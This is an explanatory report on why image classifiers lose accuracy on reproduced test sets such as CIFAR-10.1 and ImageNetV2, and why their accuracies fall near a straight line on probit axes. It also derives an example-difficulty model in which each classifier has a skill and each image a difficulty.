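# Example-Difficulty Models and the Linear Trend of Accuracies on Probit Axes

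## Reproduced test sets and the accuracy pattern to be explained

An example-difficulty model is a statistical model that assigns each test example a number for its difficulty and each classifier a number for its skill. From these two numbers it derives the chance that the classifier gets the example right. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, applies the same idea to people. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a model to explain a pattern in the scores of dozens of image classifiers on an old test and a new copy of it. Every classifier scored lower on the copy, and when the new scores were plotted against the old ones, the points lay close to a straight line.

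A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly, on a separate labelled test set. Test accuracy is useful because it estimates accuracy over the whole probability distribution of pairs of input and label that the test examples represent. For the estimate to be sound, the test examples must be random draws from that distribution, and nobody may have used them to fit or choose the classifier. Distribution shift means that a classifier is applied to examples from a different distribution than the one behind its original data. The difference can be large, as between daylight and night photographs, or too small for a person to notice.

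By the late 2010s, researchers were openly choosing classifiers by their test scores. Two benchmarks matter here. CIFAR-10, released in 2009, has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and far larger pictures. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a single website counted more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Developers commonly tuned hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) on the test images. After years of this, nobody could say how much of a 97% score on CIFAR-10 reflected an ability to classify new images rather than a fit to its 10,000 test images.

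The cleanest check would have been a second random sample that each benchmark's makers had drawn at the outset and kept hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sample, so they went back to the original image sources and repeated the collection procedure as closely as they could. This report calls the result a reproduced test set.

### Building CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) began with CIFAR-10 because its makers had documented their work well. Its images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million 32-by-32-pixel images that its compilers gathered by entering about 75,000 English nouns into search engines. For CIFAR-10, paid students picked out the images that fitted each class, and researchers then checked their choices and removed near-duplicates.

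A new test set needs the same mix of nouns as the original to be a comparable test. The most common noun in CIFAR-10's airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber", so a set full of airliners would be a different test. Recht and colleagues therefore traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun, kept the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset, and matched their proportions in the new set. One author, acting as the student labellers, looked through the existing images for each noun and chose new ones from the remaining pictures, about 9,000 in all. Another, acting as the researchers, removed images that were unclear or broke the labelling rules. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images and removed any that had a near-duplicate in the original data. They ran no classifier on the images while collecting them. They kept the set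 small because they feared running out of good pictures for some nouns and having to use doubtful ones. The set is now called CIFAR-10.1.

ImageNet took more work. Recht and colleagues reproduced its validation set of 50,000 images, which in practice serves as the test set because the labels of the official test set were never made public. Almost all of these images came from the photo site Flickr. The team searched Flickr for the name and synonyms of every class, at first within the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, and widened the search for classes that had too few images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on models trained on ImageNet. They collected 208,145 candidate images this way.

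Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid included a few original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new images. For each class, the team drew ten new images to match the distribution of selection frequencies among the old ones. The average was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the old. The team then reviewed all 10,000 images and replaced the incorrect ones over 33 rounds. The replacements made the set easier, by about 4 points for the network they tracked, so they cannot have caused the drop in accuracy that followed. The result is the main version of ImageNetV2. The team also made two versions with other selection rules.

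### The drops and the raw linear fits

The authors evaluated 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2. For the neural networks, they used existing online code and, where available, pre-trained models. The classifiers range from methods that predate deep learning, through AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition, to the best systems of 2018.

All the models lost accuracy on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10 the losses ran from 3 to 15 points. On ImageNet the reported range for convolutional networks, the standard design of the period, is 11 to 14 points, though the full results run from 10.3 to 13.6. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90% for the best 2018 model. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had already reached 89% on the original images,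 so the drop amounts to about five years of progress.

The ranking of the models hardly moved. Among the 34 CIFAR-10 models none shifted by more than four places, and among the 67 ImageNet models none shifted by more than five. Many of these small swaps involve models whose confidence intervals overlap anyway. Recht and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each set of points, in percentage points of accuracy:

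CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Resampling the data 100,000 times gave 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for the CIFAR-10 slope and −78.6 to −67.5 for its offset. For ImageNet the intervals are 1.07 to 1.19 and −26.0 to −17.8. Each offset is the value of the line at an original accuracy of zero, which no model has, so the offsets mean little by themselves. The slopes are more informative. Both exceed 1, so a gain of one point on the old test set goes with a gain of more than one point on the new one, and better models lose less accuracy between the two.

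The table below sets some of the measured accuracies beside the values that follow from the two equations.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | New accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best model) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.3 |
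| CIFAR-10: random features, 32k (weakest model) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best model) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 |

Most of the models in the table lie within half a point of the line. The exceptions are at the ends of the range, where the best CIFAR-10 model does about two points better than the line implies and AlexNet does a point and a half better. The ImageNet line excludes three classifiers that use Fisher vectors, a technique from before convolutional networks. Their original accuracies are only 21% to 35%, and the weakest loses just 6.2 points. A straight line in raw accuracy cannot fit such a wide range, and a probit transform of both axes gave a better fit.

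The pattern appears in more than one separately collected test set. The 2018 study, with 30 models, had already found a slope of 1.62 and an offset of −65.5 for CIFAR-10. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows a linear trend on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set.

### Three possible sources of the drop

Suppose that the original test set S comes from a distribution D and the new test set S′ from a distribution D′, and write A for a classifier's accuracy on any of them. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. They work with error rates; in terms of accuracy their identity becomes

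A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which using the old test set to develop a classifier inflates its accuracy on that set. The second is the distribution gap, the true difference in accuracy between the two distributions. The last is the generalization gap, which here is only sampling error because the new images played no part in developing any classifier. The identity holds whatever the values are, but only the two test accuracies can be measured, so deciding which gap is large requires further argument.

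Sampling error is the easiest to bound. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most 1 point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most 2. With the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1, the 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either way. Sampling error could therefore account for about 1 point of an 8-point drop.

The fitted slopes count against test-set reuse, the explanation most people expected. Later models come from longer tuning on the same test images. If their high scores came mainly from that tuning, their accuracy on new images would level off while their original accuracy kept rising, and the slope would fall below 1. The measured slopes are 1.69 and 1.11. The same pattern appears in one comparison from the 2018 study, where Cutout, a training technique that hides a patch of each training image, raised one network's original accuracy by 0.12 points and its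 new accuracy by about 1.5 points. A single comparison on 2,000 images is noisy, unlike the trend across all the models.

The paper acknowledges a gap in this argument. Reuse might inflate every model's score by about the same amount, in which case every model would drop and no levelling off would appear. To address this possibility, the paper reports cross-validation experiments that split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, held out each part in turn as a fresh test set, and retrained three networks on the rest together with the old test images. A VGG network that had scored 93.6% on the original test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts, against 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet gave similar results. So the old test images were not unusually easy for these networks compared with other images from the same collection. This evidence is good but not conclusive,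 because developers may also have adapted their designs to the training images.

Near-duplicate images and hyperparameters tuned to the original test set also explain little of the accuracy drop. About 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a near-duplicate in the training data, and classifiers get nearly all of these right, but removing them lowers a 93% accuracy only to about 92.4%. When the team retuned a VGG network's hyperparameters on the new images, its accuracy on them rose from 85.3% to 85.8%.

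Work since 2019 has also found little overfitting from test-set reuse. A meta-analysis of more than one hundred Kaggle data-science competitions, reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboards. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, and chose hyperparameters on either separate validation data or the test data. Tuning on the test data inflated accuracy, but on the two image benchmarks the average inflation was roughly half the ordinary variation between repeated runs. In 48.3% of the CIFAR-10 runs it was exactly zero, nearly always because both methods had picked the same configuration. Each run chose among only 30 configurations, which is much less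 selection than in a decade of published research, so the experiment doesn't limit how much a whole field could overfit a test set. It does make an 8-point effect from ordinary tuning hard to believe.

That leaves the distribution gap, which Recht and colleagues call their "leading hypothesis". It is an awkward explanation because they tried hard to make the two distributions the same. When they trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, the best reached only 53.1% accuracy, barely above chance. People do not seem to find the new ImageNet images harder, since Shankar et al. (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found the same human accuracy on both sets. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how annotators chose the images. On ImageNet, the drop disappeared when they kept only the images that crowd workers had selected most often.

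All 101 classifiers, from the best to the worst, were less accurate on the new images than on the old. On CIFAR-10, deep networks of many designs, classifiers with random features and even a network trained to resist adversarial inputs all fall near one line, so a model's old accuracy nearly determines its new one. The shift could have hurt some kinds of model and spared others, so an explanation has to account for both why every model's accuracy dropped and why the accuracies fall near a line.

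## Why probit axes fit better than raw accuracy

Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their ImageNet results better when they first converted each accuracy to its probit. The probit of an accuracy p is the point on a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the distribution to its left. In symbols, probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function. Half of the distribution lies to the left of its mean, so an accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, and lower accuracies have negative probits. About 84.1% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so an accuracy of 84.1% has a probit of about 1.

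Statisticians often use the logit for the same purpose. The logit of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). At 80% accuracy the odds are 4 to 1, and the logit is log 4, or about 1.39.

| Accuracy | Probit | Logit | Logit divided by probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −2.20 | 1.71 |
| 20% | −0.84 | −1.39 | 1.65 |
| 35% | −0.39 | −0.62 | 1.61 |
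| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.60 (in the limit) |
| 65% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 3.89 | 1.89 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 2.24 |

Both transforms stretch the ends of the accuracy scale. A gain from 50% to 51% adds 0.025 to the probit, while a gain from 95% to 96% adds 0.106. This matches the common intuition that the second gain is greater progress, since it removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the first removes only a fiftieth.

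### Why a straight line in raw accuracy must fail

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and a quantity with fixed limits can follow a straight line only over part of its range. *Accuracy on the Line* gives this as the general reason for a transform. The raw ImageNet line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts a negative accuracy on the new images when the original accuracy is below about 18%, and only about 91% for a model with a perfect original score. The CIFAR-10 line turns negative below an original accuracy of 43%. A program that guesses at random among the ten classes scores about 10% on either CIFAR-10 test set, but the line predicts −56% on the new one.

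A random guesser does equally badly on both test sets, and a classifier that got every label right would score 100% on both. So the true relation should start near the bottom left corner of the plot and end near the top right. Between the corners it has to run below the diagonal, because every model lost accuracy. Such a curve is shallow at the bottom and steep at the top.

On ImageNet, the measured drop in accuracy grows and then shrinks as original accuracy rises. The weakest model, with an original accuracy of 21.2%, lost 6.2 points. A MobileNet at 71.0% lost 13.6 points, and a NASNet at 82.5% lost 10.3 points. A straight line on raw axes cannot produce this pattern, because the drop along a straight line changes in only one direction.

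A rising straight line on probit axes never leaves the range of possible accuracies. The probit sends 0% to minus infinity and 100% to plus infinity, so on raw axes the line becomes a curve from 0% on both axes to 100% on both.

The published linear fit to raw accuracies excludes the three Fisher-vector classifiers, so they provide a simple test of it. For the strongest, which scored 35.1% on the original images, the fit predicts 18.8% on the new ones, but the model scored 24.1%.

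To compare the raw, probit and logit scales, we can draw a line on each through the same two networks, AlexNet (56.5% and 44.0%) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%), and extend it down to the Fisher-vector models. These models differ in their number of centres, which are the clusters the method uses to summarise an image.

| Fisher-vector model | Original accuracy | Measured new accuracy | Raw line | Probit line | Logit line |
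|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 centres | 35.1 | 24.1 | 21.1 | 25.3 | 26.2 |
| 64 centres | 28.3 | 19.2 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 21.0 |
| 16 centres | 21.2 | 15.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 15.8 |

The raw line's error grows the further we extend it, reaching almost 9 points for the weakest model. The probit line stays within about a point of all three measurements, which is as close as we could hope for because the new accuracies of the two anchor networks have sampling errors of up to a point.

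Top-5 accuracy is a harder test because the strong networks are close to 100%. On raw axes, the line through the same two networks predicts 17% for the weakest Fisher-vector model on the new images, but its measured accuracy is 31.0%. On probit axes, the line predicts 33%. The probit predictions are about 2 points too high for all three Fisher-vector models, so the probit doesn't straighten the relation perfectly.

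Recht and colleagues wrote their own implementation of these three classifiers, and its top-5 accuracy is 17 points below the results published for the method in the 2012 ImageNet competition. This gap matters little here, because the question is whether a model's new accuracy can be predicted from its old one, however good the model is.

### The measured fits

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the new accuracies that the line accounts for, which is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted 66 of the 67 ImageNet models. A line fitted to the raw accuracies gave an R² of 0.988 and a largest residual (the vertical distance from a point to the line) of 0.044, or 4.4 points of accuracy. A line fitted on probit axes gave 0.998 and 0.01. They left out the Fisher-vector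 classifier with 64 centres because of their theory of the trend, not because it fits poorly, and they note that all 67 models lie close to a line.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) were looking for models that rise above the trend, so they needed an accurate baseline. They took the published results for both benchmarks, added several low-accuracy classical models from scikit-learn, and compared all three scales. *Accuracy on the Line* made the same comparison with many more models.

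| Study | Test sets | Raw R² | Probit R² | Logit R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and Sra | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.988 | 0.998 | not reported |
| Andreassen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Andreassen and colleagues | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| *Accuracy on the Line* | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| *Accuracy on the Line* | ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

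The values of 1.0 are rounded. Elsewhere the same paper reports probit fits of 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2 and 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 (1,060 models each), and 0.996 for ImageNetV2 (219 models).

Andreassen and colleagues also published the constants of their logit lines, so the fit can be checked at low accuracy. On CIFAR-10 their line is logit(new) = 0.8318 × logit(original) − 0.4736. It predicts that a random guesser, with 10% accuracy on the original test set, would get 9.1% on the new one, close to the true 10%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their line maps a guesser's 0.1% to 0.1%. The added low-accuracy models probably helped bring the lines close to these points, but a straight line fitted to raw accuracies could not pass near them and also fit the strong networks.

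The probit transform cannot create a trend where none exists. *Accuracy on the Line* uses probit axes for its main experiments and still finds an R² of only about 0.40 on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset whose new test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals score from about 50% to 95% on the new one. For a synthetic change in the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, the R² is 0.94, a clear trend but a looser one than on the reproduced test sets.

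### How much depends on a few weak models

Of the 67 ImageNet models, 61 have original accuracies between 69.0% and 82.9%. The other six are two SqueezeNets and AlexNet, at 56% to 58%, and the Fisher-vector models, at 21% to 35%. Nearly all of the probit's advantage comes from these six models.

A gentle curve looks straight over a short stretch. On raw axes, the probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet has a slope of 0.74 at an original accuracy of 21%, 0.94 at AlexNet's 56.5% and 1.24 at PNASNet's 82.9%, which is a large bend over the whole range. Between 69.0% and 82.9%, however, the curve stays within about a third of a percentage point of a straight line joining its ends. This is well below the sampling error of about a point, so the 61 stronger models alone could hardly show the bend.

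Refitting the raw-accuracy line to the accuracies that Recht and colleagues list shows how the weak models affect the line. In the table, the typical miss is the standard deviation of the residuals.

| Models in the fit | Range of original accuracy | Raw slope | Raw R² | Typical miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 strongest | 69.0 to 82.9 | 1.19 | 0.991 | 0.4 |
| All 64 convolutional networks | 56.5 to 82.9 | 1.11 | 0.991 | 0.6 |
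| All 67 models | 21.2 to 82.9 | 0.97 | 0.991 | 1.1 |

The slope falls from 1.19 to 0.97 when we add weaker models, as expected from fitting a straight line to a curved relation. The slope of 1.11 therefore depends on which models we fit, not just on the two test sets. The argument against test-set reuse as the cause of the drop relied on a slope above 1, and it still holds because the slope is steepest among the best models.

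On CIFAR-10, too, the raw line's fit depends on which models are included. Its R² is 0.989 for the 34 models of the original study, which all score above 83% on the original test set, and 0.981 for the collection of Andreassen and colleagues, which adds weaker models. Within the original 34, neither scale is clearly better. For the best model, measured at 95.5% on the new test set, the raw line predicts 93.6% and the published logit line 95.0%. For the weakest, measured at 67.9%, the raw line predicts 68.1% and the logit line 70.3%.

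Six unusual models would be weak evidence on their own for a claim about the whole range, particularly since three of them share one home-made implementation. *Accuracy on the Line* provides much more evidence, having trained classifiers on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, varied their hyperparameters, and tested the neural networks after every pass through the training data. This produced models at many levels of accuracy, including poor ones from designs that normally do well. They all lie on the same probit line for CIFAR-10.2, with an R² of 0.99.

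For ImageNet, the same authors fitted a line on logit axes to standard networks only. They then added a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a linear model, all trained on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. These very weak models landed close to the line on ImageNetV2 but fitted it less well on some other test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied poses and settings. The authors leave the reason open.

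### The two-piece line

Mania and Sra point out that the bend can also be handled without a probit. They fitted two line segments to the raw accuracies, switching at the sixth least accurate of their 66 models. The R² was 0.997, only 0.0004 below that of the probit line before rounding. According to the published accuracies, the sixth least accurate model is VGG-11, at 69.0%, so the break falls at the edge of a gap of more than ten points between the five weak models and the 61 stronger ones. With no models in the gap, a sharp corner and a smooth curve fit about equally well.

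The probit line is simpler, with two free constants, whereas a two-piece line has at least three plus a breakpoint. It also stays between 0% and 100% when extended, while each piece of the broken line eventually leaves that range. However, Mania and Sra suspect that two-piece trends may be more common than probit trends, and they cite ImageNet-A as an example.

ImageNet-A, however, contains only images that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. *Accuracy on the Line* therefore fits the trend there in two pieces that meet around that network's accuracy. A selection rule based on one model's errors gives an obvious reason for a bend at that point, and neither CIFAR-10.1 nor ImageNetV2 was built with such a rule.

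### Why R² values on different scales do not compare directly

The R² values of 0.988 on raw axes and 0.998 on probit axes are not directly comparable because they weight errors differently. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the new accuracies from their mean, with both sums computed on the scale of the vertical axis. A one-point error has the same size everywhere on a raw axis, but on a probit axis it is about four times as large at 95% as at 50%, and its square is about fifteen times as large.

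The refits above also show that R² is poor at detecting a bend when a few points lie far from the rest. The raw R² is 0.991 for the 61 strongest models and still 0.991 for all 67, although the typical residual more than doubles. The six weakest models add large residuals, but they also widen the range of accuracies, and the two effects cancel.

It is fairer to compare the two fits by their residuals in accuracy points, after converting the probit line back into accuracies, than by their R² values. Mania and Sra report a largest residual of 4.4 points for the raw line and about 1 point for the probit line. The 4.4-point residual is for the weakest Fisher-vector model, which scores above the raw line. The 1-point residual is about the size of the sampling error, so the probit line leaves little to explain over a range of 60 points.

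### Probit or logit

The logit and probit transforms have almost the same shape over the range of the ImageNet results, from 15% to 83%. The first table shows that the logit is about 1.6 times the probit near 50%, 1.67 times at 15% and 1.66 times at 83%. Because this ratio is nearly constant, points that lie on a line on one pair of axes lie nearly on a line on the other. For a model with an original accuracy of 70%, the line through AlexNet and PNASNet gives 57.5% on the new images with probit axes and 57.2% with logit axes. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

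The evidence from the ends of the range is mixed. Andreassen and colleagues found that the logit fit slightly better on both benchmarks, by 0.002 and 0.001 in R², and used it for the rest of their work. In the test with the Fisher-vector models, the probit fit slightly better. Neither margin is large enough to decide between the scales, and R² is not a sound basis for comparing them, for the reasons given above. Many more models with accuracies below 20% would help, because the two lines differ there by a point or more.

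Researchers in this area prefer the probit mostly for convenience. Recht and colleagues call their use of the normal curve "somewhat arbitrary" and say that other S-shaped functions would also be plausible. They chose it because, if image difficulty is also normally distributed, each model's accuracy has a simple formula and the probit line is exactly straight.

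## A model with one difficulty per example and one skill per classifier

Recht and colleagues first tried to model the line in 2018, with only two levels of difficulty. They supposed that both CIFAR-10 test sets mix easy images with hard ones, in different proportions, and that a classifier's error rate on hard images is always the same multiple of its error rate on easy ones. A classifier with twice the error rate on easy images then has twice the error rate on any mixture. The new error rate is therefore a fixed multiple of the old one, and the accuracies lie on a straight line that passes through 100% on both axes. (The paper's last equation omits the constant term of this line.)

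The measured error rates did not all rise by the same factor. In the 2018 results, AlexNet's error rate rose from 18.0% to 31.1%, a factor of 1.7, while that of DARC, a modified ResNeXt network, rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, a factor of 3.1. The 2018 paper presented the model only as an illustration, and the same group's ImageNet paper replaced the two levels with a continuous scale.

### From difficulty and skill to accuracy

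In the newer model, Recht and colleagues give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, both numbers on the same scale. The probability that the classifier is correct on the image is Φ(s − τ), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84.1% when skill is one unit higher, and 15.9% when it is one unit lower.

A classifier's response curve is this probability as a function of difficulty. It falls from almost 1 for very easy images to almost 0 for very hard ones. In the paper's formula, a larger τ means a harder image, so the curve decreases in τ. The paper's text instead describes τ as a measure of how "easy" an image is and the curve as increasing, but the results follow from the formula.

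The last assumption is that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is the average of its response curve over that distribution:

accuracy = E[Φ(s − τ)], where τ ~ N(μ, σ²).

We can compute this average without evaluating an integral. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw ε falls below x, so Φ(s − τ) is the probability that ε < s − τ, or equivalently that τ + ε < s. The response curve is therefore equivalent to a threshold rule in which the classifier is correct exactly when the image's difficulty plus standard normal noise is less than the classifier's skill.

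The accuracy over the whole test set is then the probability that τ + ε falls below s when both τ and ε vary. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and their means and variances add. Here the sum has mean μ + 0 and variance σ² + 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

If every image has the same difficulty, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to the response curve. If σ is very large, accuracy is close to 50% whatever the classifier's skill, because most images are either very easy or very hard for it, in about equal numbers.

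Taking the probit of both sides removes Φ:

probit(accuracy) = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

On a probit axis, then, accuracy is a linear function of skill, with constants that depend only on the test set.

### Eliminating the skill

Now let the same classifiers face two test sets. The original has difficulty mean μ₁ and spread σ₁, the new one has μ₂ and σ₂, and each classifier keeps its skill. Write z₁ and z₂ for a classifier's probit accuracy on the two sets. The formula for the original set gives the skill as

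s = μ₁ + z₁√(σ₁² + 1).

Putting this into the formula for the new set gives

z₂ = u·z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

The slope u and offset v depend only on the two test sets, not on the classifier's skill, so every classifier lies on the same line. The slope is greater than 1 when the new images vary less in difficulty than the old ones, and the offset is negative when the new images are harder on average. If only the mean difficulty changes, the slope is exactly 1. The next section checks this prediction against the measured accuracies.

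### An example with three classifiers

In this invented example, difficulty on the original test set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, so √(σ₁² + 1) = 1.5. Difficulty on the new test set has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.5625, so √(σ₂² + 1) = 1.25. The new images are harder on average but vary less in difficulty. The slope is u = 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 and the offset is v = −0.75/1.25 = −0.6.

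| Classifier | Skill | Original probit | Original accuracy | New probit | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | −0.6 | 27.4% |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.6 | 72.6% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 97.7% | 1.8 | 96.4% |

Classifier B's skill of 1.5 gives it a 93.3% chance of classifying an original image of average difficulty correctly. Its accuracy on the whole original set is only 84.1%, because it loses more on the harder images than it gains on the easier ones. On the new set, the probit of its accuracy is (1.5 − 0.75)/1.25 = 0.6, and the line gives the same value, 1.2 × 1 − 0.6.

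The three classifiers lose about 23, 12 and 1 points. On raw axes the line from A to B has a slope of 1.32 and the line from B to C a slope of 1.75. On probit axes both slopes are 1.2.

### What the probability means for a classifier that always gives the same answer

A trained classifier normally gives the same label every time it processes the same image. Its probability of being correct on that image is therefore either 0 or 1, so Φ(s − τ) cannot be its success rate over repeated attempts at the image.

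Φ(s − τ) can mean the share of images of difficulty τ that the classifier gets right. The noise ε is then a fixed number for each pair of classifier and image, covering everything that makes the image easier or harder for that classifier than its difficulty alone would suggest. For example, one network may correctly classify an image with an odd camera angle that another gets wrong. The accuracy formula still holds if, across the test set, these numbers follow a standard normal distribution and are unrelated to difficulty. Mania and Sra likewise treat the classifiers as fixed and take probabilities over images.

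The probability could also refer to training runs. Retraining a network from different random starting weights gives a classifier with nearly the same accuracy but somewhat different errors, and Φ(s − τ) could be the share of such runs that get the image right. The skill then describes the training recipe, not one trained network. Both interpretations give the same line.

We cannot tell from accuracies alone how much of the variation is noise. If we double every skill, both difficulty means and both total spreads (to 3 and 2.5) in the example above, all six accuracies stay the same, but the variance of the original difficulties rises from 1.25 to 8, while the noise variance stays at 1. To separate difficulty from noise, we need to know which images each classifier gets right. Without noise, a better classifier would get every image right that a worse one does. For every pair among 66 ImageNet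 classifiers, Mania and Sra measured how often the less accurate classifier was right where the more accurate one was wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of the images for all pairs, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. So the classifiers come close to sharing one order of difficulty, but there is some noise.

Recht and colleagues write that the model "should not be seen as the true explanation" but hope that it will inform experiments on natural variation in test sets. The model does show that one small change in a test set can lower every classifier's accuracy and still keep the points on a line. It does not settle whether real images have a single difficulty.

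### Which assumptions the line needs

The same paper also states, without proof, that a variety of other simple response curves would give the same linear relationship. In the plots, the classifiers all lie close to one curve, and it is a separate fact that this curve is straight on probit axes.

The single curve does not depend on normal distributions. Let the noise ε have any distribution at all, and let F₁ and F₂ be the cumulative distribution functions of difficulty plus noise, τ + ε, in the two test sets. A classifier with skill s is correct when τ + ε falls below s, so its accuracy is F₁(s) on the original set and F₂(s) on the new one. Working backwards from the original accuracy to the skill, and forwards to the new accuracy, gives

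new accuracy = F₂(F₁⁻¹(original accuracy)).

This function is the same for all classifiers, so all the points lie on one rising curve, whatever the shapes of F₁ and F₂.

The classifiers fall on a single curve only if each has the same skill on both test sets and the noise has the same distribution for every classifier. Suppose we add a fourth classifier, D, to the example above. Like B, it scores 84.1% on the original images, but its noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Whether D answers correctly depends less on difficulty, so its accuracy falls less on the harder test set. Repeating the derivation with 4 in place of 1 under the square roots gives D a new accuracy of 76.5%, against 72.6% for B. A mixture of classifiers like B and D would form a scattered band instead of a single curve.

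For the curve to be straight on probit axes, F₁ and F₂ need not be normal themselves. The exact condition is that a single increasing rescaling of the skill axis, g, turns both distributions into normal ones. (This assumes that F₁ and F₂ are continuous and strictly increasing.)

To see that the condition is enough, suppose that g(τ + ε) is normal in both test sets, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations d₁ and d₂. Because g is increasing, τ + ε falls below s exactly when g(τ + ε) falls below g(s). The accuracy on test set k is therefore Φ((g(s) − m_k)/d_k). Eliminating g(s), as we eliminated s before, gives a straight line with slope d₁/d₂ and offset (m₁ − m₂)/d₂.

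The condition is also necessary. Suppose the points lie exactly on a line, so that probit(F₂(s)) = u·probit(F₁(s)) + v for every s, with u positive. Let g(s) = probit(F₁(s)), so that skill is measured by probit accuracy on the original test set. Then F₁(s) = Φ(g(s)), so the rescaled difficulty plus noise is standard normal in the original set. In the new set, F₂(s) = Φ(u·g(s) + v), so the rescaled difficulty plus noise is normal with mean −v/u and standard deviation 1/u, which are 0.5 and 0.83 in the invented example.

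Very different difficulty distributions can therefore give exactly the same line. Replacing every skill s in the example with eˢ, and every sum τ + ε with its exponential, gives the images a strongly skewed difficulty distribution with a long tail of hard images. The noise now multiplies difficulty instead of adding to it. Each classifier is still correct on the same images, so no accuracy changes.

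Even when no rescaling makes both distributions normal, the curve can be almost straight. Suppose that there is no noise, that the original difficulties follow an exponential distribution, in which harder images are steadily rarer, and that every difficulty is 1.5 times as high in the new set. A classifier of skill s then gets a share 1 − e⁻ˢ of the original images right and 1 − e^(−s/1.5) of the new ones. Original accuracies of 15.9%, 50% and 84.1%, which have probits of −1, 0 and 1, correspond to new accuracies of 10.9%, 37.0% and 70.7%. A straight probit line through the two outer points predicts 36.5% for the middle one, which is half a point too low. This range is slightly wider than that of the ImageNet classifiers, and the sampling error on 10,000 images is about twice that difference.

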